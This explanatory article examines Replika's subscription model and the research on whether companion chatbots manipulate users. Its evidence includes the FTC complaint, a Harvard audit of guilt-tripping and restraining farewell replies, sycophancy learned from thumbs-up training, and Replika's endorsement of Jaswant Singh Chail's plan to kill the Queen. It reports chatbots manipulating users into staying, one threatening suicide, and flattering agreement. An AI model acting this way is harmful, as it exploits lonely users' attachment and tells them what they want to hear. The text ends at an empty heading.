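# Replika's design and the research on emotional manipulation and engagement

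## How Replika works, how it earns money, and what its critics allege

Replika is an app for phones and the web that gives each user one AI companion, meaning a chatbot sold as a friend, partner or confidant. Luka, Inc., a San Francisco company, launched it in 2017, five years before ChatGPT. Its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, started writing the software out of grief for a friend who had died in a car accident in 2015, according to an interview with her, *AI Can't Replace a Therapist, But Millions Use It Like One* (Rödder, 2026). Kuyda stepped down as chief executive in early 2025 to start another company and stayed on as an adviser. Dmytro Klochko has run Replika since.

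Researchers and campaign groups argue that Replika's design keeps people talking longer and makes them more attached than is good for them. Managers at Luka, the company that makes Replika, say the app exists to improve people's lives outside it. Both accounts could be partly true, and how true each is depends a good deal on what the app does and how Luka makes money from it.

The number of people who use Replika is less clear than the company's publicity suggests. Replika's fact sheet lists more than 42 million users worldwide. Ellerton (2026) notes in *Are Chatbots Better Partners?* that these are registered users by the company's own count, and such totals normally include people who tried an app once and never came back. Kahn (2023) reported far smaller company figures in *Stigma of dating a chatbot will fade, Replika CEO predicts*, with two million active users, 500,000 of them paying.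 Fortune (2024) printed the same two figures eleven months later. They are old, but they give a better sense of scale than the 42 million does.

### What a new user meets

A new user answers questions that the software uses to shape the chatbot, then designs a character. eSafety's *Replika*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, lists the choices: skin tone, clothes, hobbies, personality traits, and a role such as friend, sibling, mentor or romantic partner. The character appears as a three-dimensional avatar in a room, with a chat window. The user can type, send voice messages or make calls. The app stores facts from conversations so that the companion can bring them up later, for example by asking how a job interview went.

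Much of this is anthropomorphic design, meaning features that present software as having feelings, a body, a past or a life of its own. *AI Companion App Replika Faces FTC Complaint* (Chow, 2025) describes how Replika companions produce detailed backstories, with a family and past relationships, and keep a "diary" of supposed thoughts and memories. Chow notes that general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, by contrast, mostly remind users that they are not human and cannot feel. In the interview with Rödder, Kuyda answered that Replika does tell users it is an AI, and that people form deep relationships with dogs and cats without mistaking them for humans.

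In 2026 Luka released Replika 2.0, which it calls the first full rebuild in the app's history. It has video calls, a new memory system and more lifelike avatars. Replika's App Store listing also advertises connections to the user's other apps and "proactive check-ins", which are messages the companion sends without waiting for the user to open the app. The rebuild makes the research harder to assess, because every study from before 2026 examined an older product.

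The app is rated 18+. Kuyda told Rödder that most users are over 30 and many are over 40, though the App Store listing still includes an old line from Forbes saying its main users are between 18 and 25. Campaigners say that many teenagers get past the age check, which asks users for their age but doesn't require proof.

### What is free and what Luka sells

Luka offers a basic version of Replika for free and charges for more. Tools.us.org, a software directory that checked the company's pages on 3 December 2026, lists the US prices in *Replika AI Companion*. The free plan includes around 100 messages, one short voice call and a few selfies (pictures of the companion). Plus costs $79.99 a year and includes unlimited chat, full memory, voice calls and selfies. Max costs $89.99 a year and adds call time and more selfies each week. Prices differ by country.

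The company's help pages use other names for the subscriptions, Pro and Ultra, and show more plainly what Luka thinks people are paying for. The first benefit listed for Pro is the option to set one's relationship status to "Romantic Partner". Replika advertises Ultra as offering deeper "emotional connection" and "elevated emotional intelligence". Users can also buy gifts and in-app currency.

So a large part of what Luka sells is closeness, which means users' attachment brings in its revenue. For a maps app, attachment would be a side effect. This isn't damning on its own, since people also pay for closeness in other settings, such as therapy and dating sites.

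### Why longer use could pay

In the software business, engagement is how much a person uses an app, measured in time, messages, words or return visits. Churn is users leaving an app or cancelling a subscription.

An app that shows advertisements can earn more when people use it longer, because each extra minute is another chance to show one. Replika doesn't seem to make money this way. Harvard researchers who audited how companion apps respond to goodbyes list advertising as a source of income for its competitors PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai, but not for Replika. According to Tools.us.org's summary, Luka's privacy policy also rules out using the content of conversations for advertising.

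Luka earns the same $79.99 from an annual subscriber who talks for one hour a week as from one who talks for ten. The heavier user probably costs Luka more, because outside AI companies generate the companion's replies and presumably charge by usage. That may be why extra call time comes with the most expensive plan.

Any money Luka makes from engagement must come later, through renewals, upgrades and purchases. If a constant share *c* of subscribers cancels each year, the average subscriber makes 1/*c* annual payments. At 50 percent churn, that is two payments, or about $160 on the Plus plan. If churn fell to 40 percent, the average would rise to two and a half payments, or about $200, which is a quarter more. These rates are hypothetical, but in any subscription business a modest fall in cancellations substantially raises revenue per subscriber. If people who talk daily and feel attached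 are also slower to cancel, Luka has a reason to encourage daily conversation and attachment.

Free users have a cap of around 100 messages, so the more they talk, the sooner Luka asks them to pay. According to the company's figures, three in four active users were not paying in 2023, so Luka had many people left to convert.

All of this establishes a motive for manipulation, but a motive is weak evidence. Every subscription business wants to keep its subscribers, and most try to do so partly by making something people like.

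### What a charge of manipulation has to show

Critics often describe Replika's features as dark patterns. A dark pattern is a design that steers users into acting in the company's interest and against their own, whether or not anyone intended it. The standard example is a subscription that takes one tap to start and a phone call to end. Covering unintended effects matters more for chatbots than for cancellation pages, which somebody has to design. A language model may produce a clingy reply because it learned from human writing, in which people are often clingy, even if nobody at the company asked for it.

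To make the charge stick against Replika, a critic needs three links:

- The tactic is present in Replika itself, and not only in some other companion app.
- It changes what users do or feel, compared with what they would have done or felt without it.
- The change serves Luka at the user's cost.

Critics allege that Replika tries to manipulate users into staying, that this works, and that it harms them. Evidence for one of these claims is easily mistaken for evidence of all three. Screenshots can prove that a companion app sends messages begging users to stay, but not that users stay. An experiment with a purpose-built chatbot can show that such messages work without showing that Replika sends them. Harm is the hardest claim to establish. Someone who talks for another twenty minutes because the conversation is good has lost nothing, and if they renew their subscription because the app got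 them through a bad winter, both they and Luka have benefited. Critics have to point to something worse, such as money the user regrets spending, lost sleep, lapsed friendships or distress.

### The complaint to the Federal Trade Commission

On 28 January 2025, three American groups made the most formal version of the charge in a 67-page complaint against Luka to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The groups were the Tech Justice Law Project, which was already behind a lawsuit against the rival app Character.AI, and two youth advocacy organisations, the Young People's Alliance and Encode.

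According to Encode's announcement, the groups relied on 15 U.S.C. § 45, the section of the FTC Act that bans unfair or deceptive business practices. They filed under 16 CFR § 2.2, which lets members of the public ask the agency to act. Under the statute, a practice is "unfair" only if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. This test is close to the three links above, but it requires weighing the user's injury against the benefits and does not require showing that the company gained. Deception is usually easier to establish because anyone can read a misleading advertisement.

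Much of Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP, Young People's Alliance, and Encode File FTC Complaint* concerns advertising. It alleges that Luka promised therapeutic benefits without clinical validation, misstated scientific research, and made unsupported claims about language teaching and financial coaching. It also alleges that Luka published testimonials from nonexistent users with real people's social media handles. These allegations are serious if true, but they concern how Luka attracts customers and reveal little about how it keeps them.

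The filers allege that Luka designs its chatbots to be as human-like as it can, that users become emotionally dependent as a result, and that this dependence exposes them to mental, financial and social harm. They say young and neurodivergent people are most at risk. They also allege love-bombing (intense affection very early in a relationship, which creates attachment before trust has been earned) and upgrade prompts timed to emotional moments. Sam Hiner, who directs the Young People's Alliance, told Chow that the bots were designed "to manipulate people into spending more time online".

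In the blog post *Replika Controversy 2026*, Alex, a critic of Luka and regular user of the app, considers the complaint partly overblown because most freemium apps blur premium content and show upgrade prompts. Alex finds the timing of the prompts much harder to excuse.

The filers asked the FTC to investigate, but by December 2026, nearly two years later, the agency had announced no investigation or case against Luka. Alex reported no formal action by March 2026. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026), a late-August survey of legal pressure on the industry, mentions the complaint but no response to it. The FTC generally keeps investigations confidential, so it could have opened one without announcing it.

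The FTC has taken up AI companions in other ways. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, not including Luka, to hand over information about their companion products. In its letter, the FTC (2025) first asked how the companies "monetize user engagement". The Tech Justice Law Project welcomed the inquiry. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) explains that this type of study is separate from a law enforcement investigation. The agency went further in October 2026, when it subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in a consumer protection inquiry, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

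Politics may partly explain the silence. Andrew Ferguson became chair of the FTC in the month the groups filed. A few months earlier, in a statement on targeted advertising, he had warned regulators against creating "categories of permitted and prohibited emotional responses", a line Chow quotes. Someone with that view is unlikely to act quickly against an app for making users too attached to it. Nobody with the power to demand Luka's internal records has publicly tested the claims about its design, so the lack of a ruling is not a finding in the company's favour.

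Luka has lost one regulatory case, in Italy, where the data protection authority fined it €5 million in 2025. The decision concerned age checks, the legal basis for processing personal data, and transparency. It does not support the charge of manipulation, though it is sometimes cited as evidence for it.

### What the company says

Chow reports that Luka did not respond to several requests from TIME for comment on the complaint. Luka's leaders have spoken about the wider criticism elsewhere.

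Kuyda talked to Rödder about eight months after the filing. She conceded that the risk of isolation was "big", compared the technology to a knife that can kill or make a salad, and said that responsibility lies with the founders of companion apps, not their users. She also said that research on Replika had found reduced loneliness and fewer suicidal thoughts. She did not want legislators involved and expected the industry to develop better standards with researchers. Rödder suggested that charging for intimacy might bind users more tightly to the app. "If it helps you feel better – why not?" Kuyda replied. On that view, whether attachment and payment are a problem depends on whether the user benefits.

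Klochko (2026) is more explicit about the goal in an open letter of May 2026, *AI isn’t the problem, it just forgot real life*, which says that the company wants to help users "flourish in real life" and is building its largest update around that single aim. Klochko's examples describe a companion that encourages someone to text a long-lost friend or pick up an old hobby. The App Store listing makes the same promise, that the right AI "doesn't keep you in". According to *Mi novia es una IA y me ha dejado* (Sofia, 2026), an article in the periodical Desde Abajo, Luka also says that it has limited explicit romantic content and added warnings against emotional dependence. If the warnings work as described, they go against Luka's short-term interest, and the company deserves some credit for them.

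The rest is hard to check from outside. A check-in that prompts a lonely person to ring their sister also brings that person back into the app, and it would look much the same whether Luka built it to encourage the call or to win a subscription renewal. Outsiders could tell the difference if they knew which measure Luka's staff use to decide whether to keep a feature, which could be minutes of use, renewals, or how users are doing six months on. Neither Kuyda in the interview nor Klochko in the letter names one.

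## What Replika says when a user says goodbye

Anyone can say goodbye to Replika and read the reply, though outsiders can't see how Luka's staff choose which features to keep. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, a Harvard Business School working paper, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) said goodbye 200 times each to Replika and five other apps. They then ran three experiments on how such replies affect people. The paper is the closest thing so far to a direct test of the charge against Replika, although the three experiments did not involve Replika.

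A manipulative farewell is a chatbot's use of guilt, curiosity, pressure or restraint to delay a user who has said goodbye. According to Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, the project grew out of earlier work in which Julian De Freitas, the first author, and his team found that chatbots made people less lonely. De Freitas then wanted to look at the possible harms, and chose goodbyes because they are a clear sign that the user wants to leave.

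### How often people say goodbye to a chatbot

Users can close an app without saying goodbye, so the researchers first checked whether people say it anyway. They searched three collections of conversations for 60 farewell expressions, including abbreviations such as "gtg" and "ttyl". Users said goodbye in 23.2 percent of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in 11.5 percent of 20,810 conversations with Flourish, a wellbeing app. The rate was 11.8 percent in 2,198 conversations from the team's earlier loneliness study. Goodbyes were more common in longer conversations, and in some of the longest, more than half of users said goodbye.

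None of these conversations came from Replika. If Replika's users say goodbye about as often, and the app responds as it did in the researchers' test, between 4 and 7 percent of conversations would contain a manipulative farewell. The figure may well be higher for devoted users, who probably have longer conversations. Still, most people seem to close the app without saying goodbye.

### The audit of six apps

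In the audit, OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user. It chatted with each companion for four exchanges and then sent a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers recorded the next reply. They created a new Replika profile for every conversation so that data stored from earlier ones could not affect the result.

Two of the authors read the replies and sorted the manipulative ones into six types. FOMO stands for fear of missing out.

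| Tactic | How it works | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | Suggests that the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Emotional neglect | Implies that leaving hurts the chatbot | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% |
| Emotional pressure to respond | Presses the user to answer questions | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 20% |
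| FOMO hook | Hints at something the user will miss | "By the way I took a selfie today" | 16% |
| Physical or coercive restraint | Implies that the user can't leave without permission | "No, you're not going", after a described grab of the arm | 13% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Continues as if the user had not sent it | Carrying on with the earlier topic | 3% |

The shares pool all the apps and add up to more than 100 percent because some replies combined tactics.

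Of Replika's 200 replies, 62 (31 percent) were manipulative. The rates were much higher for PolyBuzz (59 percent) and Talkie (57 percent), and lower for Character.ai (26.5 percent) and Chai (13.5 percent). Flourish produced no manipulative replies. With 200 conversations per app, the margin of error puts Replika's rate between roughly 25 and 38 percent, so its gap with Character.ai is too small to show which app has the higher rate.

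De Freitas and colleagues' headline average of 37.4 percent leaves out Flourish. Including it would lower the average to 31 percent. Futurism's *Dark Pattern Trap*, part of the early press coverage, put the average at 43 percent. That figure probably comes from an earlier draft, because the later version of the paper still has "nearly half" in its closing discussion, which doesn't fit 37.4 percent. Leaving out both Chai and Flourish gives 43.4 percent, but it's only a guess that the researchers calculated it that way.

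How bad Replika's 31 percent is depends on which tactics make it up. De Freitas and colleagues report only the pooled shares in the paper and leave the breakdown by app to a web appendix, so the lines in the table aren't necessarily Replika's. Plenty of friends say "You're leaving already?" and mean nothing by it, but a companion that describes seizing the user's arm would alarm most people. The tally counts each as one manipulative reply, so it should be interpreted carefully. The two coders agreed almost perfectly on Replika, but they had also devised the categories, so their agreement doesn't show whether the categories are too broad.

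Even so, the audit is decent evidence that Replika sent messages of this kind in 2025. Luka is also easier to hold responsible for them than some competitors would be, because it supplies Replika's companion itself, whereas users write the popular characters that the researchers talked to on Character.ai. The audit took place before the first experiment, on 24 May 2025, so it doesn't show how Replika 2.0 handles a goodbye.

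### Whether the messages keep people talking

To test whether manipulative farewells work, the researchers built a chatbot, Jessie, on GPT-4 and recruited 1,161 adults online. Each person chatted with Jessie for 15 minutes. A pop-up then told them to say goodbye and offered three ready-made farewells. Jessie answered with either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative lines from the audit. The researchers did not test the sixth tactic, ignoring the goodbye, although Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) says all six tactics worked. Participants could then press a button to end the conversation or continue for up to ten more minutes.

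All five lines kept people longer than the neutral goodbye did. The last column of the table below comes from a separate experiment, in which other people rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using an app that sent each message.

| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds stayed | Intent to quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| FOMO hook | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
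| Restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Premature exit | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

The paper's best-known claim, that these tactics raise engagement "by up to 14x", comes from the FOMO row. People who received Jessie's line, "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing," sent 3.60 messages on average, against 0.23 in the neutral group. The difference of 3.37 messages is 14.7 times the neutral average, so the figure measures the increase over the neutral group, not the plain ratio, which would be nearly 16.

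The 14x figure is so high partly because most people who got a polite goodbye simply left. In absolute terms, the FOMO hook added about 82 seconds and 15 words, and people's messages averaged around five words each. This is a large effect for a one-line message and would be hard to attribute to chance, but it doesn't mean that users stayed for hours.

Some of what the researchers counted as engagement came from people trying to leave, though an app's usage statistics would record them as active users. The researchers read 250 conversations, 50 for each tactic, in which the participant had sent at least one more message. In 75 percent of them, the participant restated that they were leaving. After the restraint line, a third pushed back with replies such as "Are you threatening me?"

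### Curiosity, anger and good manners

The researchers asked participants how they had felt just after Jessie's reply, and tested whether curiosity, anger, guilt or enjoyment could explain how long they stayed. They used mediation analysis, which tests whether a message changes a feeling and whether people who report more of that feeling also stay longer.

Curiosity helped explain the effect of the FOMO hook on time, messages and words. Anger helped explain the extra messages and words for all five tactics, but not the extra time. De Freitas and colleagues interpret this as reactance, the anger and resistance people feel when their freedom to choose seems threatened. Users who feel cornered write to object and then leave.

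Enjoyment explained none of the effect. This is the paper's main reason for calling the messages manipulative, since a reply that kept people chatting because they enjoyed it would just be a good reply. In a second experiment, with 1,160 people, the FOMO hook raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale, while enjoyment stayed at about 57.

Guilt didn't explain the results either, even though many of the lines try to provoke it. The researchers had partly expected this, because guilt usually depends on an existing bond and participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes. Someone who has talked to the same Replika every night for two years might respond quite differently.

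Most of the extra chatting probably had some cause other than curiosity. In the second experiment, curiosity accounted for only six or seven extra seconds and about a quarter of a message. Yet the hook's total effect in that experiment was about as strong, by the paper's measures of effect size, as in the first, where it added 82 seconds and more than three messages. Self-ratings are noisy, and noise tends to shrink estimates like these, but probably not by this much.

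Politeness may be one reason people keep writing after they say goodbye, since it is rude to walk off when someone says they have one more thing to tell you. The researchers classed every reply they read after a FOMO hook as curious, but a polite person with no interest in the answer would also write a typical reply such as "Sure what is it?" Across all the tactics, 43 percent of the people who kept writing did so politely. One of them replied to the restraint line by offering to come back "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST".

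Politeness doesn't fully explain why people kept replying, because a courteous reply takes one message and they sent three or four. Once they asked what the "one more thing" was, they were back in a live conversation with GPT-4, which in at least one case kept pleading with the participant to stay. The experiment therefore measured the combined effect of the opening line and whatever the chatbot wrote next.

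The second experiment also compared people who had chatted for five minutes with those who had chatted for fifteen, and the hook worked equally well on both groups. De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette that nobody should feel immune, since five minutes was enough. That seems fair for hooks that rely on curiosity, but the two durations are too close to show much about companions that people have kept for months.

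### Which messages drive people away

Tactics that keep users chatting after a goodbye can also make them want to quit the app. In the last experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange on a fictional app called Companiona and rated how they would react. The needy line ("I exist solely for you") raised intent to quit from 46 to 70, and the restraint line raised it to 74. Both lines also made people more inclined to warn others about the app and to think the company deserved a lawsuit. The FOMO hook had no measurable effect on any of these reactions.

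People who had never used the app and had no relationship to lose made these guesses from a screenshot. Cancellations by real subscribers would be much better evidence, but the ordering is believable. Some participants in the first experiment went on Reddit unprompted to complain that Jessie was "clingy" and "possessive", and one compared it to an ex-girlfriend who had threatened suicide.

Participants in De Freitas's study rated the FOMO hook as more manipulative than the neutral reply, but they didn't mind it enough to want to leave. Their ratings are slightly at odds with De Freitas's comment to Karpas that people are not very good at detecting manipulation when it takes this form.

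Users who notice the manipulation may still have some protection from it. The abstract for the team's 2026 talks, which appears in both Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026) and Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), adds that curiosity has a weaker effect when people perceive manipulative intent. The researchers call this a "cognitive defense". If the finding holds up outside the laboratory, a hook should lose force with repetition, presumably because users learn that what it promises is rarely worth hearing.

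The results on quitting make it less clear that these replies are profitable for Luka. An extra 82 seconds of chat earns nothing from a subscriber, and a reply that makes people want to cancel costs money. If Replika's 62 replies were mostly needy, they look more like a mistake than a strategy, unless Luka's staff were tracking minutes of use instead of renewals. The replies make more commercial sense if they were mostly FOMO hooks, which appear to keep people chatting without losing much goodwill.

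The pattern across apps doesn't establish a motive either. PolyBuzz and Talkie carry advertising and had the highest rates, but Chai also carries advertising and had the lowest rate of the five.

### How far this applies to Replika's users

No real Replika users took part in the audit or the experiments. A language model played the user in the audit, and paid participants in the experiments talked to an imitation companion. The researchers told these participants when to say goodbye, so many may not have particularly wanted to leave. People with no strong wish to leave are easier to delay than people who need to be somewhere.

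The artificial setting could also have made the effect look too small. Participants had no shared history with Jessie and no reason to care about its feelings, whereas many Replika users do care about their companion. The interviews in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) give some idea of what happens in longer relationships. Chen and Hiniker spoke to 16 young adults who had dated AI companions, 13 of whom also shared chat excerpts. Several described companions that followed every message with another question. One woman's companion on Character.AI threatened to kill itself when she tried to end the relationship, which frightened her enough to put her off AI relationships. Only two of the 16 had used Replika, one of whom hesitated to delete it after a farewell conversation. The interviews make it plausible that guilt matters more in real relationships than it did in the experiments,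 but the sample is too small to show how often it does.

Nobody outside Luka knows why Replika produces these replies. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that Luka may have optimised the model for engagement, that its developers may have instructed the model to reply this way, or that the behaviour may have emerged by accident during training. The researchers found no such replies from Flourish, and they take this as a sign that a company's intentions shape what its app does. The result does show that a companion app can let users leave without manipulating them. But Flourish is only one app, with a different purpose, and we can't infer from it what anyone at Luka intended.

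A Replika spokesperson told WIRED in October 2025 that the companion lets users log off easily and even encourages them to take breaks, and that the company would keep reviewing the paper's methods and examples. The statement is consistent with the audit's finding that more than two-thirds of Replika's replies contained nothing the coders considered manipulative, but it doesn't explain the other 62. Luka could clarify this better than anyone by publishing how often its current model tries to delay a goodbye and how long users stay when it does. No independent team appears to have repeated the audit on Replika, although it would take little more than a few hundred short conversations.

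Companion-chatbot laws mostly don't address manipulative farewells. According to Karpas in News Decoder's *How hard can it be to break up with a bot?*, most of the hundreds of bills in US states would require chatbots to remind users that they are not human, and the EU now has a disclosure rule too. De Freitas and colleagues argue that manipulative farewells also fit the EU AI Act's wording on manipulative techniques, but the Act bans these techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm, and an extra minute of chat is much less serious than that.

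## Early affection and constant agreement in conversation

Affection and agreement can appear in any message, so if either works as a tactic, it probably matters more than manipulative farewells, which only reach users who say goodbye. Both are also harder to judge, because warmth and support are much of what people want from a friend.

Critics call the early affection love-bombing, and researchers call the constant agreement sycophancy, which is a chatbot's tendency to agree with users and praise them regardless of merit.

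### How affection and agreement could deepen attachment

According to social penetration theory, people grow close by revealing a little about themselves, seeing how the other person responds, and adjusting how much they reveal next. A companion that declares its affection in the first few days skips most of this process. The user may feel invited to reciprocate and reveal something personal. When the companion mentions that detail a week later, it seems to know the user, which makes the next disclosure easier.

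Agreement could encourage engagement by making the companion easier company than people. Friends get tired, take the other side in an argument and want to talk about their own day. The Debrief quotes researchers who studied 29 Replika users as concluding that many preferred talking to the chatbot over talking to humans.

A young woman who used another app, BIMOBIMO, gave Chen and Hiniker a clear example. She told her companion that she gave up easily when things got hard, and it replied that retreating was "actually a very smart thing to do". She said that she then trusted it more and asked for its judgement more often.

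### How Replika produces its replies

Luka publishes some information about this, most of it general. According to Replika's help centre, the app combines Luka's own language models, models from other companies and scripted dialogue. Luka's staff therefore chose some of the lines companions say, but users can't tell which ones. The memory system draws on patterns across a user's whole conversation history, and Luka tells users that it becomes "more personalized the longer you engage with it".

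Users can give any message a thumbs up or a thumbs down. In an undated blog post on safety, Replika says that Luka uses these votes to train its model, and that the model "may start agreeing too much" when users upvote replies that agree with them.

Training on user preferences can turn a mild preference for agreement into a strong habit. If users prefer the agreeing reply to the disagreeing one 60 percent of the time, a standard training method scores the agreeing reply higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Training then multiplies the odds of agreeing by *e* raised to the power 0.41/β, where β controls how closely the model has to stick to its earlier behaviour. If β is 0.2, a model that used to agree half the time ends up agreeing about 88 percent of the time. Luka hasn't published its settings, so these numbers are only illustrative.

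According to the same post, Luka's staff also put together several hundred sample answers to teach the model to stand up for itself and reject discriminatory statements. The company reports that this helped in short exchanges but did not fully solve the problem.

Luka has acknowledged that its training can produce sycophancy. It hasn't said that it wants sycophancy or that it trains companions to declare love early, and critics who claim either are inferring it. The inference has some basis, because one of the measures in the post is a pop-up that asks users whether a conversation makes them feel happy, neutral or sad. A company that improves its model by this measure will favour replies that feel good at the time, whether or not they help the user later.

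A paying user complains in a review on Replika's App Store page that, after several updates, the companion "agrees to all I say".

### The love-bombing allegation

The accusation of love-bombing comes from the groups that filed the FTC complaint against Luka. Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance told Chow that the companions send "very emotionally intimate messages early on" to get users hooked. The Tech Justice Law Project's summary of the complaint doesn't use the term and alleges emotional dependence more generally.

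A 2023 study of Replika, cited in Chow's article, found that companions tried to speed up the relationship by "giving presents" and by starting conversations about confessing love. Some users became attached in as little as two weeks.

This is reasonable evidence that Replika companions pushed for closeness early, but much weaker evidence that the pushing made users attach faster. "As little as two weeks" describes the fastest cases, and lonely people may attach quickly to anything that listens to them. Separating the effect of the pushing from the effect of loneliness would require comparing these users with others whose companions didn't push for closeness early.

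Early escalation also happens in products whose makers don't sell romance. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants, who used Claude and Gemini, said her relationship began when the chatbot ended an essay by thanking "my human partner". She asked what it meant, and it asked whether she would be willing. A language model can apparently pick up this behaviour even when its maker doesn't profit from it, though Luka would still be responsible for leaving it in Replika.

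### Harmful replies that users posted to Reddit

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, studied real users' conversations with Replika. They downloaded six years of public posts, up to March 2023, from r/replika, the largest Reddit forum for the app. They used software to extract the text from users' screenshots, which gave them 35,390 conversation excerpts from 10,149 people.

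Two researchers coded 2,000 excerpts by hand and settled on 13 kinds of harmful behaviour. GPT-4o then sorted the other 33,390. Its labels matched the human coders' moderately well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.66, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It also seems to have labelled excerpts as harmful more readily than they did. The humans found harmful behaviour in 23 percent of their 2,000 excerpts, but the figure for the full collection was 29 percent.

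The table lists the categories most relevant to relationships. Zhang and colleagues report each as a share of the 10,314 harmful instances. The last column shows the same counts as a share of all 35,390 excerpts.

| Behaviour | Instances | Share of harmful instances | Share of all excerpts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual misconduct | 1,678 | 16.3% | 4.7% |
| Disregard for the user's feelings | 1,358 | 13.2% | 3.8% |
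| Domination and control | 639 | 6.2% | 1.8% |
| Manipulation | 365 | 3.5% | 1.0% |
| Infidelity | 314 | 3.0% | 0.9% |

Control means openly coercive or possessive behaviour. When one user asked whether to leave work early, Replika said yes, "because you want to spend more time with me!" Manipulation is subtler and includes guilt-tripping, deception and nudges to buy things.

Replika disregarded users' feelings more often than it tried to control or manipulate them. When one user mentioned that their daughter had been bullied, Replika replied that it was Monday and time to get back to work. Replies like this suggest a weak language model more than a product carefully tuned to keep users.

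These percentages don't show how common these behaviours are in ordinary use. People post screenshots of what they find funny, moving or alarming, and some of the excerpts came from users who had deliberately provoked the companion, for example by handing it a virtual gun, so the sample probably overstates the share of dramatic harm. Few people would bother to post a routine compliment, so the milder behaviour that critics worry about is probably underrepresented.

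None of the 13 categories covers early affection or constant agreement. Zhang and colleagues discuss agreement, which they call "algorithmic conformity", and mention users who worried about Replika's "positivity bias". In one of the examples they quote, a user praised the Nazi leader Heinrich Himmler and Replika answered "I love him too". They don't count how often Replika agreed like this, so the best-known dataset on its behaviour has no figure for sycophancy.

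### One user's account

Chen and Hiniker's study, from September 2026, is much smaller but follows whole relationships. Two participants had used Replika. One preferred a rival, Nomi, because its pictures looked more like a real person. The other, participant 14, was a 21-year-old woman who had used Replika for one to three months several years earlier.

One user recalled that her companion "always followed up" with another question after everything she said. As the app learned more about her, she found the companion more endearing. Once, she asked it whether she would still be single at college and die alone with her cats. The companion told her she would meet plenty of people and added "you have me". She said this was when it began to seem like a person rather than a tool.

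After her exams, she decided she no longer needed the support, but the farewell conversation made her hesitate to delete the app. When she logged back in years later for the study, the companion told her it had missed her.

Her account fits the theory well, since closeness grew with disclosure and made leaving harder. But the closeness grew gradually, unlike in love-bombing. When she said she would like to go out and talk to people, the companion said it might be good for her to go, then reminded her that she always had it. Luka could defend that reply as encouragement to go, though its critics could object to the reminder. She did eventually leave, and she described getting support through a stressful period. She was speaking from memory and didn't contribute chat excerpts to the diary part of the study, so nobody can check her wording against the original conversation.

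### The Chail case

The most serious example of agreement from a Replika companion comes from an English criminal case. On Christmas Day 2021, police caught Jaswant Singh Chail, then 19, in the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. He told an officer that he had come to kill the Queen. The New Daily (2023) reported that he wanted to avenge the 1919 Jallianwala Bagh massacre, in which British troops killed hundreds of Indians, and that he had told only Sarai, his Replika companion, about the plan.

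Chail and Sarai exchanged thousands of messages, many of them sexual. The prosecution read some of them out in court. When he told Sarai he was an assassin, it said it was impressed. When he said his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, it called this very wise.

The chatbot, Sarai, can't have given Chail the idea of the killing, because he had thought about it since adolescence. According to The Journal, he bought the crossbow in November 2021 and joined Replika on 2 December. Sarai may have strengthened his resolve in the last three weeks.

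Chail's mental state makes the companion's influence even harder to isolate. In *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard*, the judge noted that he had heard conflicting psychiatric evidence (Hilliard, 2023). The BBC (2023) reported that Chail had heard voices and had imaginary friends, although a psychiatrist who treated him was not struck by any evidence of psychosis. According to Durbin, Mackintosh and White (2023), Hilliard concluded that Chail's homicidal thoughts came before he became psychotic. The judge therefore imposed a prison sentence, with Chail to stay in a secure hospital until he was well enough to serve it.

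Sarai, the only confidant Chail chose, agreed with his plan, whereas a friend might have argued with him or called the police. The case is strong evidence that Replika had few limits on what it would agree with in 2021. It doesn't suggest manipulation for profit, because Luka had nothing to gain from what Chail did.

Kuyda responded to wider criticism of harmful replies by saying that "you just can't account for every single possible thing" people say in chat, and that the technology had improved a great deal (Washington Post, quoted in Chow). Her first point is fair for obscure remarks, but a companion app should be able to catch a stated plan to kill someone. Luka's blog post now describes filters that check every message for unsafe content.

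### Whether agreement makes people trust a chatbot more

In 2025 Myra Cheng and colleagues tested agreement with users in 11 leading AI models other than Replika. The models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than human advisers did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone.

Cheng's team then ran two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. People who got the sycophantic version were more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers more highly, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. This is the best evidence that sycophancy can bring users back while doing them some harm, because the same experiments show both effects, though willingness to return after a short session does not establish dependence.

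In an experiment with 224 people the same year, Yuan Sun and Ting Wang found that agreement raised trust in a chatbot that was otherwise not very friendly, but lowered trust in one that was already friendly, because it seemed less authentic. Replika is among the friendliest chatbots, so constant agreement may help it less than Cheng's results suggest, and the App Store reviewer's complaint is consistent with this. The experiment was fairly small, though, and someone who has used a companion chatbot for a year may judge its sincerity differently.

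### Loneliness, benefit and dependence

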